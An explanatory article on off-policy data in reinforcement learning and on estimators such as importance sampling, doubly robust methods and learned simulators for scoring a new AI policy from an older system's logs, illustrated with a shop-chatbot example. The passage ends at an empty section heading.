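# Off-policy data in reinforcement learning, and why static test sets are hard to use for training or checking an AI system

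## What is off-policy data?

Off-policy data is a record of one system's decisions that people use to train or test a different system. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. A policy is the rule that chooses the actions, now often a neural network, and it gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Data is on-policy if the current version of the policy under study produced it, and off-policy if it came from any other source, such as a human expert, another company's model or last week's version of the same network.

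The distinction began as a technical point about learning algorithms. It now also matters for safety testing, because developers often check a new language model on questions, conversations or task records that earlier systems helped to produce. How much they can learn about the new model from this material depends on how its policy differs from those of the earlier systems.

### The basic vocabulary

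*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the situation in which the policy acts, here the current temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 if the resulting temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off the rest of the time. The room then warms or cools, and its new temperature is the next state. The thermostat's actions influence the temperature, but physics determines how fast the room heats.

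A full run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, written $T$. The value of a policy is the total reward one should expect from running it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less unless $\gamma=1$. A single state also has a value, which is the total reward expected from that point on.

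The probability of any particular trajectory $\tau$ is a product:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\Pr(s_0)\times\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\times\Pr(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\times\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\times\Pr(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\times\cdots$$

The probability of a recorded trajectory is the chance of starting in state $s_0$, multiplied at each step by the chance that the policy $\pi$ picks the recorded action in the current state and the chance that the environment then moves to the recorded next state. Changing the policy changes only the $\pi$ factors. This is why people expect to learn about one policy from another's records, and it makes it possible to reweight those records.

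Occupancy is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. For the thermostat, it includes the share of the time that the room is at 69°F with the heater on. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use a discounted version, in which early visits weigh more than late ones:

$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[q_0(s,a)+\gamma\,q_1(s,a)+\gamma^{2}\,q_2(s,a)+\cdots\right]$$

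Here $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, at step $t$, the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The policy's value over an unlimited horizon is the average reward over all pairs, weighted by these shares and divided by $1-\gamma$. So a tester who knew the shares and each pair's average reward could calculate the policy's value without running it.

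### Language models as policies

For a language model, the state is all the text so far: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and whatever its tools have returned. Researchers differ on what counts as one action. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, treats each token (the word or piece of a word that a model emits at each step) as an action. The textbook on human feedback usually treats a whole answer as one action, so a prompt and its answer form a complete trajectory with a horizon of one. For agents that work over many turns, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a stretch of generated text, such as one tool call (a request to outside software), as a single action.

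A 300-token reply is 300 decisions if each token counts as a decision, but only one if the whole reply does. Two papers about the same model can therefore report very different horizons, and the interpretation of any error that grows with the number of decisions depends on how they were counted.

Tasks also differ in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of unit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) contrasts training on single answers, where the episode ends once the model replies, with training agents, where the model's actions change the world and tool results or user messages feed into the next step. Such an agent usually sees only part of the world. For example, two customers may type identical messages but have different orders in the shop's database. Until the model looks up the orders, the two cases are the same state to the policy.

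Language models tend to receive a single reward at the end of a task. A program can check whether the final code passes its tests, or a second model trained on human preferences can score the answer. In a safety test, the score might record only whether the model did something harmful.

A policy also includes more than network weights. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes a language-model agent's policy as the model plus its generation settings and the code that turns its text into a valid action. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how random each token choice is. Changing the temperature changes the action probabilities, so records from a model at one temperature are off-policy for the same model at another, though perhaps only slightly.

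### Behaviour policy and target policy

Consider a language model that handles customer service for an online shop. When a customer asks for something, such as cancelling an order, the model either asks for confirmation or acts at once. The old model acts at once 10% of the time, and the developer has trained a new model that does so 80% of the time. Suppose that, with either model, acting at once causes an error, such as cancelling the wrong order, in 5% of cases, and asking first causes one in 1%. Over 1,000 conversations, we would expect the following.

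| | Acts at once | Errors | Asks first | Errors | Total errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 5 | 900 | 9 | 14 | 1.4% |
| New model | 800 | 40 | 200 | 2 | 42 | 4.2% |

The old model, which produced the records, is the behaviour policy, and the new model, which the developer wants to score, is the target policy. The developer has only the old model's 1,000 conversations and wants to find the 4.2% figure before any customers use the new model. The plain average of the records is 1.4%, which is correct for the old model but only a third of the correct figure for the new one.

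The records do contain some information about the new model, since the old model acted at once in 100 of the conversations and the outcomes are on file. How much they contain depends on coverage, which is the extent to which the recorded data includes the states and actions that the target policy would reach. The minimum condition, as Li and colleagues state it, is that every state-action pair the target policy can visit has a positive probability of appearing in the data. If the old model had always asked first, the records would contain no cases of acting at once, however many conversations were recorded. Even when this condition is met, coverage can be thin. The new model would act at once in 800 of 1,000 conversations, but the developer has only 100 recorded cases of that action, about five of them errors. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for regions that a target policy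 visits often but the behaviour policy's records barely cover.

The example assumes that acting at once is equally risky for every request, but in real records the risk nearly always depends on the request. An actual model might act at once only when the request is simple. Its records would then contain no cases of acting at once on a complicated request, which may be where the new model does badly. Counting how often each action appears would not reveal this gap.

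### Off-policy learning and offline learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused terms, "off-policy" and "offline", by who gathers the data and when. In on-policy learning, the current policy acts, the algorithm updates it from the results, and the updated policy gathers the next batch. In classic off-policy learning, every version of the policy adds its experience to a common store, and the algorithm trains the newest version on all of it. Much of this data is old, but new data keeps arriving. If training overestimates the value of an action, the policy will eventually try that action, and the worse-than-expected result will go into the store.

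In offline learning, a new policy is trained on a fixed dataset, and no more data can be collected. The dataset came from some behaviour policy, possibly an unknown one, and the new policy doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fairly describes this as an extreme case of off-policy learning, since offline learning always uses off-policy data, while many other off-policy methods also collect new data during training. A developer who has only a fixed set of old conversations for judging a new model faces the same limitation in testing.

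Data can also be only slightly off-policy, as is common when training large language models. In *FlashREINFORCE*, worker machines generate trajectories using periodic snapshots of the model, while a separate learner keeps updating the weights. By the time a trajectory reaches the learner, the snapshot that generated it, which is the behaviour policy, may be several updates old. The paper distinguishes policy lag, the snapshot's age in updates, from policy drift, which is how far the learner's token probabilities have moved from the snapshot's. More lag doesn't always mean more drift, since ten tiny updates may change those probabilities less than one large one.

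The same paper recommends storing each token's probability as the model generates it. Computing it later may give a different number, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. So even data whose version number matches the current model's may be slightly off-policy.

### Why anyone uses old records

Running the new policy and observing the results would answer most of these questions directly, but this often costs too much, takes too long or puts people at risk. Levine and colleagues give medicine as the clearest case. No clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already have treatment histories that record the actions physicians chose. In their milder example, a shop chatbot, every trial needs a live customer, but a shop with human sales staff can record the conversations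 they already have with customers. Old data also saves work when trials are feasible. A kitchen robot with records of cooking one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers may need few or no new trials to learn a soup with onions and carrots.

Testers also use off-policy data because they need some evidence before release. Li and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems before they go on the market, and that road-testing an updated driving system across varied traffic and terrain is costly. Records from the previous version or from human drivers are already available.

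In AI companies, the pressure to use off-policy data comes mostly from computing time. *AsyncOPD* (2026), a study of training on slightly outdated model output, explains that a strictly on-policy learner must wait for new output from the current model before every update. On reasoning tasks, that output is long and takes a lot of computing time to generate, so the learner's hardware sits underused. Training goes faster if generation continues while the learner trains on earlier output, but that output is then stale, and learning from it can make the model worse.

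### Why a policy shapes its own data

Supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers attached, often uses fixed datasets. The same set of labelled photographs can train or test many image classifiers, as long as the photographs resemble those the classifiers will process in use.

A label can be used to grade any answer, but a record of a decision contains only the outcome of the action that somebody took. If a photograph is labelled "cat", then "dog" is wrong, even if nobody has tried that answer. When the old service model asked a customer for confirmation, nobody found out what would have happened if it had acted at once. Levine and colleagues call such "what if" questions counterfactual queries. They see them as the core of offline learning, since a policy must sometimes act differently from the records to do better than them.

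The other difference is that a policy's actions affect which states come next, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Suppose the owner of the thermostat wants to save fuel and considers a new one that heats only when the room falls below 60°F. The old thermostat has kept the room near 70°F all winter, so its records hold thousands of readings around that temperature and hardly any around 60°F. The physics of the room is the same under both policies, but the new one would keep the room at temperatures it almost never reached under the old one. The owner therefore can't learn from the records how long the room takes to recover from those temperatures.

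The same thing happens in the shop once a conversation runs past the first decision. When the model acts at once and gets it wrong, the next state is a cancelled order and an annoyed customer, and somebody has to notice and repair the mistake. The new model would reach that state about 40 times in 1,000 conversations. The old model's 1,000 recorded conversations contain about five such cases, and in each of them the old model made the repair. A developer can therefore learn very little from these records about how the new model behaves after its own mistakes.

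How strongly this applies depends on the task. If each trajectory is one prompt and one answer, and the prompts come from a fixed list, as in the standard set-up that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt. The remaining problem is that the data has no outcomes for answers nobody gave. Within an answer, though, each token still becomes part of the state for the next one. When an agent makes fifty tool calls in a row, each call can lead to files, error messages or web pages that the earlier system never saw, and every later decision starts from there.

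## How can one policy's records be used to score another?

Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate how well another, the target policy, would perform. Most methods either reweight the recorded outcomes or use them to learn a model that predicts the target policy's outcomes, and some do both.

The online shop's example is small enough to work by hand. Scaled up to 10,000 conversations with one decision each, the old model's log holds 1,000 cases of acting at once, with 50 errors, and 9,000 of asking first, with 90. Count an error as $r=1$ and anything else as $r=0$, so that a policy's value is its error rate and lower is better. The simplest estimate is the plain average of the log:

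$$\hat J_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i=\frac{50+90}{10{,}000}=1.4\%$$

This estimate is right for the new model only if the new model acts like the old one or the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. Neither is true here. A longer log would not help, because a million conversations would give 1.4% again with a smaller margin of error.

### Reweighting single decisions

Importance sampling corrects the average by giving each record a weight, which is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. With $\pi$ for the target policy and $b$ for the behaviour policy, the estimate is

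$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

The new model acts at once 80% of the time and the old one 10%, so each record of acting at once gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Each record of asking gets 0.2/0.9 = 0.222. The 50 errors from acting at once now count as 400, and the 90 from asking count as 20:

$$\frac{50\times 8+90\times 0.222}{10{,}000}=\frac{400+20}{10{,}000}=4.2\%$$

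That is the new model's true error rate, obtained without running the new model. The method works because the old model's probability cancels. Each action appears in the log in proportion to $b$, so multiplying by $\pi/b$ leaves $\pi$.

Importance sampling still needs coverage, and the weight for each request must use the old model's probability for that request. The example can use 10% throughout only because it treats all requests as equally risky.

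Under these conditions the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over many repeated logs. Any single log can still mislead. The standard error in the shop example is about 0.56 percentage points, against 0.20 for 10,000 fresh conversations with the new model. A common gauge of this loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of on-policy samples that would be as informative as the reweighted log. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a study of ways to score language models, calculate it from the weights alone:

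$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the shop's 10,000 records this gives about 1,550. The standard errors imply a lower figure, about 1,260, because most of the errors fall among the heavily weighted records.

Chance also affects how often each action appears. Suppose the old model happened to act at once in 1,100 of the 10,000 conversations, with 55 errors, and asked in the other 8,900, with 89. The error rate for each action is the same as before, but importance sampling now gives 4.6%, because the weights add up to 10,778 instead of 10,000. Self-normalised importance sampling, also known as weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights:

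$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This brings the estimate back to 4.27% but introduces some bias in small samples. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that record's outcome. The bias shrinks as the log grows and is usually worth accepting. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that the self-normalised versions tended to be more accurate than the unbiased ones. However, *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (2017) describes regimes in which each version is suboptimal.

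### Reweighting whole trajectories

When a task takes several decisions, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its decisions. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the tester need not know how customers or tools behave. For the decisions up to step $t$, the cumulative weight is

$$w_{0:t}=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{b(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

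Trajectory-wise importance sampling multiplies the whole reward of a trajectory by its full weight. The per-decision version multiplies each reward only by the weights of the decisions that came before it or produced it:

$$\hat J_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^{(i)}_{0:T-1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r^{(i)}_t,\qquad \hat J_{\text{per-dec}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,w^{(i)}_{0:t}\,r^{(i)}_t$$

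If a conversation's three decisions have weights of 8, 0.222 and 8, its full weight is their product, 14.2. The per-decision version gives a reward that arrived right after the first decision a weight of only 8, because later decisions could not have affected it. Both versions are unbiased, and the per-decision one usually varies less. When the only reward comes at the end, as it often does for language-model agents, the two versions are identical because every decision comes before the reward.

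The main weakness of importance-sampling estimators is that long products of weights are very unstable. Jiang and Li (2015) report in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers regard the self-normalised per-decision version as the most practical of these estimators. It also did best of the four that Voloshin and colleagues compared, particularly when trajectories were short and the policies were similar.

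### Learning a value function from the log

A tester can avoid weights by estimating the average outcome of each action from the log, then averaging those estimates using the new policy's probabilities. In the one-decision example, the error rate in the log is 5% for acting at once and 1% for asking. The new model's rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%, and the calculation doesn't use the old model's probabilities.

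With several decisions, the outcome of an action includes everything that happens later, and what happens later depends on the policy. The quantity to learn is $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a simple way to do it, fitted Q evaluation. It uses single recorded steps, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary guess $Q_0$, say zero everywhere. In each round it computes a target for every recorded step,

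$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

and then fits a new function $Q_k$, often a neural network, that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$ with the smallest squared error. After enough rounds, the estimate of the policy's value is the average of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_0)\,Q(s_0,a)$ over the recorded starting states.

Each round carries information one step further back. Suppose the shop now counts lost customers, and 20% of customers leave when their order was wrongly cancelled and the model offers a refund. In the first round, the algorithm learns a value of 0.2 for offering a refund in that state. Acting at once leads to that state 5% of the time, so if the new model would always offer a refund there, the algorithm gives acting at once a value of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 lost customers in the second round. If the new model would argue with the customer instead, the algorithm would use the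 value of arguing, which it can learn only if the log includes cases where the model argued.

Estimates of this kind vary much less from log to log than importance sampling estimates do, but they can be biased. A network too simple to represent the true value function will get it wrong no matter how much data it has. Jiang and Li stress that a tester generally can't measure this bias from the data. Voloshin and colleagues nevertheless found that when data was scarce, fitted Q evaluation was the best choice among methods that rely on a learned model.

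### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the learned value function and uses importance weights to correct its mistakes. For one decision it is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\left(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right],\qquad \hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$$

The first term is the value model's prediction for the new policy. The second is the difference between the observed outcome and the model's prediction for the recorded action, reweighted to the new policy.

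Suppose the value model wrongly puts the error rate for acting at once at 2% instead of 5%, and is right about asking. Its own estimate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8%. It would also predict 20 errors among the 1,000 records of acting at once, where the log has 50. The 30 missing errors, each with a weight of 8, add 240/10,000 = 2.4%, which brings the estimate to the correct 4.2%.

Now suppose the value model is right but the weights are wrong, because the tester mistakenly believes that the old model acted at once 16% of the time. The weight for acting at once is then 5 instead of 8, and plain importance sampling would give 2.7%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 4.2%, because the value model predicts exactly as many errors as the log contains, which leaves no difference to reweight. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right, apart from sampling noise, if either the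 weights or the value model is right. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is the value model's 1.8% plus a correction of 1.5%, or 3.3%. This is closer to the correct 4.2% than either method gets alone, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

Jiang and Li extended the estimator from one decision to many by applying the same correction at every step, working back from the end of the trajectory:

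$$\hat J_t=\hat V(s_t)+w_t\left(r_t+\gamma\,\hat J_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of the single decision at step $t$, and the estimate after the last step is zero. Setting $\hat Q$ to zero everywhere turns this back into per-decision importance sampling. A good $\hat Q$ makes the bracket small, so a large weight multiplies a small number and the estimate varies less. Even a good $\hat Q$ can't remove variation from the environment, such as customers reacting differently to the same reply.

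The estimator stays unbiased only if the value model is independent of the records the estimator is applied to. Jiang and Li therefore split the log in half, fit the value model on one half and apply the formula to the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. A target policy trained on the log also needs separate records for its evaluation.

One test of the method used 5,000 recorded runs of random driving in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The method was more accurate than both plain and self-normalised importance sampling for all four target policies. On a sailing problem, self-normalised importance sampling matched it for two of the four policies.

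Later estimators combine importance sampling and learned models in other ways. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that earlier importance-sampling estimators often failed to beat a plain learned model of the environment, and that its own estimators often do, frequently by orders of magnitude. One of them, MAGIC, can use a doubly robust estimate for part of a trajectory and a learned model for the rest. In the comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions, compared with 24% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 5% for the best importance-sampling method. No method was consistently best, and the doubly robust ones lost their advantage when the importance weights were poor.

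### Weighting visits instead of trajectories

Two policies can take very different routes and still visit the same states equally often. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy moves counterclockwise 80% of the time. A typical recorded run of 20 moves has 16 clockwise and 4 counterclockwise, so its trajectory weight is $(1/4)^{16}\times4^{4}$, or about one in 17 million. Yet by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often in the long run.

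Marginalised importance sampling exploits this by weighting each recorded step by how often the two policies visit that state and action, which is a ratio of occupancies. The average reward per step under the target policy is

$$\bar r_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\cdot r(s,a)\right]$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state $s$. On the circle the first ratio is always 1, so no weight is ever larger than 4, however long the run.

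The difficulty is that nobody has seen the target policy's visits. Liu, Tang and colleagues infer the ratio from a balance condition: in the long run, the share of time spent in a state must equal the share arriving there from other states. If $w(s)$ is the correct ratio, then for every function $f$ of the next state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\left(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-w(s')\right)f(s')\right]=0$$

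Their algorithm searches for a $w$ that keeps this expression close to zero even for the least favourable $f$ in a large family.

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, adapted the idea to tasks of fixed length, where visits may never settle into a stable pattern. They estimate the target policy's state shares one step at a time, starting from the first states, which both policies share:

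$$\hat J_{\text{MIS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\hat d^{\,\pi}_t(s^{(i)}_t)}{\hat d^{\,b}_t(s^{(i)}_t)}\;\hat r^{\,\pi}_t(s^{(i)}_t)$$

Here $\hat r^{\,\pi}_t(s)$ is the estimated reward of the target policy in state $s$. The error is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the horizon if the tester knows both policies' action probabilities, the log includes every state the target policy can reach, and the ratios have an upper limit. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a doubly robust form, which is accurate if either the visit ratio or the value estimate is accurate.

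Weighting by state visits helps only when different trajectories pass through the same states. This rarely happens with a language model whose state is all the text so far. Only one sequence of actions and replies leads to a given text, so the ratio of visits is again the product of all the earlier weights. To avoid this, a tester would need a summary of the text that merges similar histories but keeps what matters for the next step.

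### When the old model's probabilities are missing

Every method that uses weights needs the behaviour policy's probability for each recorded action. If the log lacks these probabilities, *Reinforcement Learning* suggests estimating them from the data. This can even improve the result. In the unlucky log above, the old model acted at once in 11% of conversations instead of the expected 10%. Using the observed 11% and 89% as its probabilities gives weights of 7.27 and 0.225, and an estimate of exactly 4.2%. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same data often gave lower error than the true ones, because they correct for this kind of chance variation in the log.

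The shop has only two actions to count, but when action probabilities are poorly estimated, the errors multiply along the trajectory. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the horizon. Underestimating each recorded action's probability by 2% would make the weight of a 50-step trajectory 2.7 times its correct value. Voloshin and colleagues found that when the behaviour policy was badly estimated, both importance sampling and doubly robust methods did worse than simple learned models.

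Logs of language models often contain only the text. A tester who still has the old model can run the recorded answers through it to compute the probability of each token, but the results may be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan checked this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. One of their target policies was a clone of the model that produced the log, so every weight should have been 1. The effective sample size should therefore have been 100% of the log, but it was 26% with the recomputed probabilities.

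They also tested whether 13 estimators could rank five policies, using GPT-5's grades as the reference. Self-normalised importance sampling ordered 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. Generating fresh answers with each new model, and scoring them with a cheaper AI judge calibrated to GPT-5's grades, ordered 94% correctly. For single answers, running the new model is usually better, since generating text is cheap and most of the cost is in grading it.

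Agents are harder to run safely, and their action probabilities are harder to obtain. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe a case from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. The agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there, and the surrounding software replaced this inadmissible command with "go to cabinet 1". The probability of the executed action is the total probability of every text the software would have turned into it, and nobody can list all those texts. In their logs, the old model also always chose its most likely token, so other actions had no chance of being chosen, even when their token probabilities were above zero.

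### Learned simulators

The remaining approach is to learn the environment itself. From the log, the tester fits a model of which state follows each action, what reward comes with it and when the task ends. The new policy then runs inside this simulator, and the estimate is the average total reward over $M$ simulated runs:

$$\hat J_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\hat r^{(m)}_t$$

This method needs no behaviour probabilities, but the simulator must be accurate in every state the new policy reaches, including those the old policy rarely visited. Small errors also accumulate, because each simulated state is the starting point for the next.

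Liu, Xiong and colleagues built such a simulator for language-model agents, called ADWM. An encoder compresses each recorded observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. A second network turns these into eight vectors that the agent reads instead of words. The agent then writes an action, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it over 50 steps, produces the compressed form of the next observation. Other small networks predict the reward and whether the task is over. When a simulator writes text token by token, one early mistake can spoil the rest of the page, and ADWM avoids this by producing the whole observation at once. The method needs access to the new model's internals, because the eight vectors must fit its input layer.

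ADWM's simulator pushes each observation towards ones that would make the agent's later actions likely. The justification for this is weak, because a real web page doesn't depend on what its visitor will do next. The derivation multiplies the log's trajectory probabilities by the new agent's action probabilities but doesn't divide by the old agent's. In the shop example, the same omission would give 31% instead of 80% for how often the new model acts at once. The omission does less damage in ADWM because the agent chooses its own actions inside the simulator, so only the observations are distorted. In the ranking tests, removing the push towards likely actions made results worse. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the correlation with the true order fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

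The tests covered four sets of agent tasks, with 256 to 744 recorded trajectories for each simulator. For each new agent, the researchers made five versions that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They ran all of these in the real environment and checked whether each estimator put them in the right order. Averaged over six comparisons, the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect order and −1 a reversed one, were:

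| Estimator | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | +0.48 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 |
| Simpler learned model | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in all six comparisons, but each had only five or ten points, and the 95% interval for one was −0.91 to +1.00. The baselines were also at a disadvantage. The weights relied on the imperfect token probabilities described above. The new agent's full action probabilities were unavailable, so fitted Q evaluation was run as if the agent always picked the highest-valued action, and therefore hardly evaluated the agent's actual policy.

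The task was also easy in a way the average doesn't show, because an agent that acts at random more often nearly always does worse. In the five comparisons that involve a single agent, ranking the less random version higher would give a mean correlation of 0.93 on the published scores, against 0.82 for ADWM. The researchers had noticed a related problem in fitted Q evaluation, which scored about +0.9 everywhere until they removed a step that lowered its estimates as the random share rose. Ranking different agents of similar quality would be a harder test. The sixth comparison partly does this by pooling two agents, and ADWM's correlation there was +0.81.

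As estimates of how well an agent performs, ADWM's numbers are far too high:

| Agent's task | True score, no random actions | ADWM estimate | True score, all random | ADWM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments) | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, agent after one training round | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
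| ALFWorld, agent after three training rounds | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The better ALFWorld agent completes a quarter of its tasks, but the simulator estimates its success rate at 79%. When all its actions are random, the agent completes none, yet the simulator still estimates 78%. A developer therefore could not use these estimates to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to release.

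## Why do these estimates fail when policies differ or tasks are long?

Off-policy estimates can fail when the log contains too few examples, or none, of something the target policy does. If there are none, more data of the same kind won't help. If there are too few, the estimate may be right on average but far off for any particular log. More data helps in that case, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

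### Missing cases

Suppose the shop's old model had always asked first. A log of 10,000 conversations would then hold about 100 errors from asking and no information about acting at once. The new model acts at once 80% of the time, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% (if acting at once never causes an error) to 80.2% (if it always does).

The usual calculations barely reveal this problem. Each record of asking gets a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2, so importance sampling estimates the new model's error rate at 0.2%, and the self-normalised version estimates it at 1%. The true rate is 4.2%. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size formula gives the full 10,000. The only sign of trouble is that the weights average 0.2 when they should average 1, and self-normalising removes that sign. A value function fitted to the log will produce an estimate for acting at once, but that estimate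 depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### How noise grows with the number of decisions

Now return to the old model that acts at once 10% of the time, and suppose that each conversation contains several independent decisions. The noise depends on the mean squared weight of a decision:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]=\frac{0.8^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.2^2}{0.9}=6.44$$

The weights average 1, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by the mean squared weight. For conversations with $T$ independent decisions, the mean squared weight is $6.44^T$.

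| Decisions per conversation | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.44 | 1,550 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 241 |
| 3 | 268 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,725 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 11,100 | 0.9 |

In conversations with five decisions, the new model acts at once on all five 33% of the time, while the old model does so in one conversation in 100,000. About nine in ten logs therefore contain no such conversation, and the estimate leaves out a third of what the new model does. If a log does contain one, that conversation gets a weight of 32,768. If it had an error, it alone would push the estimated share of conversations with errors above 300%.

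In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) prove that this pattern is general. As trajectories get longer, a typical weight shrinks exponentially towards zero, while a few enormous weights keep the average at 1. In the shop, a typical weight falls by about two thirds with each decision. Under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of trajectory-wise importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the horizon, and it grows faster the more the policies differ. If the mean squared weight of a decision is at most $M^2$ in every state and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance from one trajectory of $T$ decisions is at most $T^2M^{2T}$.

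The shop's two models differ a lot, but smaller differences cause the same problem over longer tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a programme that decides, in each of up to 64 periods, whether to give a family an extra home visit. The mean squared weight of a decision is at most 1.64 in each of the five states. Even so, 500 recorded trajectories have an effective sample size of about 130 when each contains 4 decisions, and about 2 when each contains 16.

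Tiny differences between language models can make these estimates fail. Suppose the old model chooses between two words with equal probability at each token, and the new model prefers one of them by 55% to 45%. The mean squared weight is 1.01 per token, but it grows to about 20 over a 300-token answer and about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. At that length, 10,000 recorded answers would be less informative than one answer from the new model. If the new model's preference were 50.5% to 49.5%, the same growth would take about 100,000 tokens, which an agent can produce in one long task. Counting the whole answer as a single action doesn't help, because the answer's weight is still the product of its tokens' weights.

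Per-decision importance sampling avoids the exponential growth only in special cases, for example when the largest possible weight times the discount factor is at most 1. The largest weight in the shop example is 8, so to meet this condition, each step's reward would have to count for at most an eighth as much as the previous step's. The doubly robust estimator uses the same products of weights, so it stays accurate over long tasks only if its value model is already good.

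### When weighting visits helps

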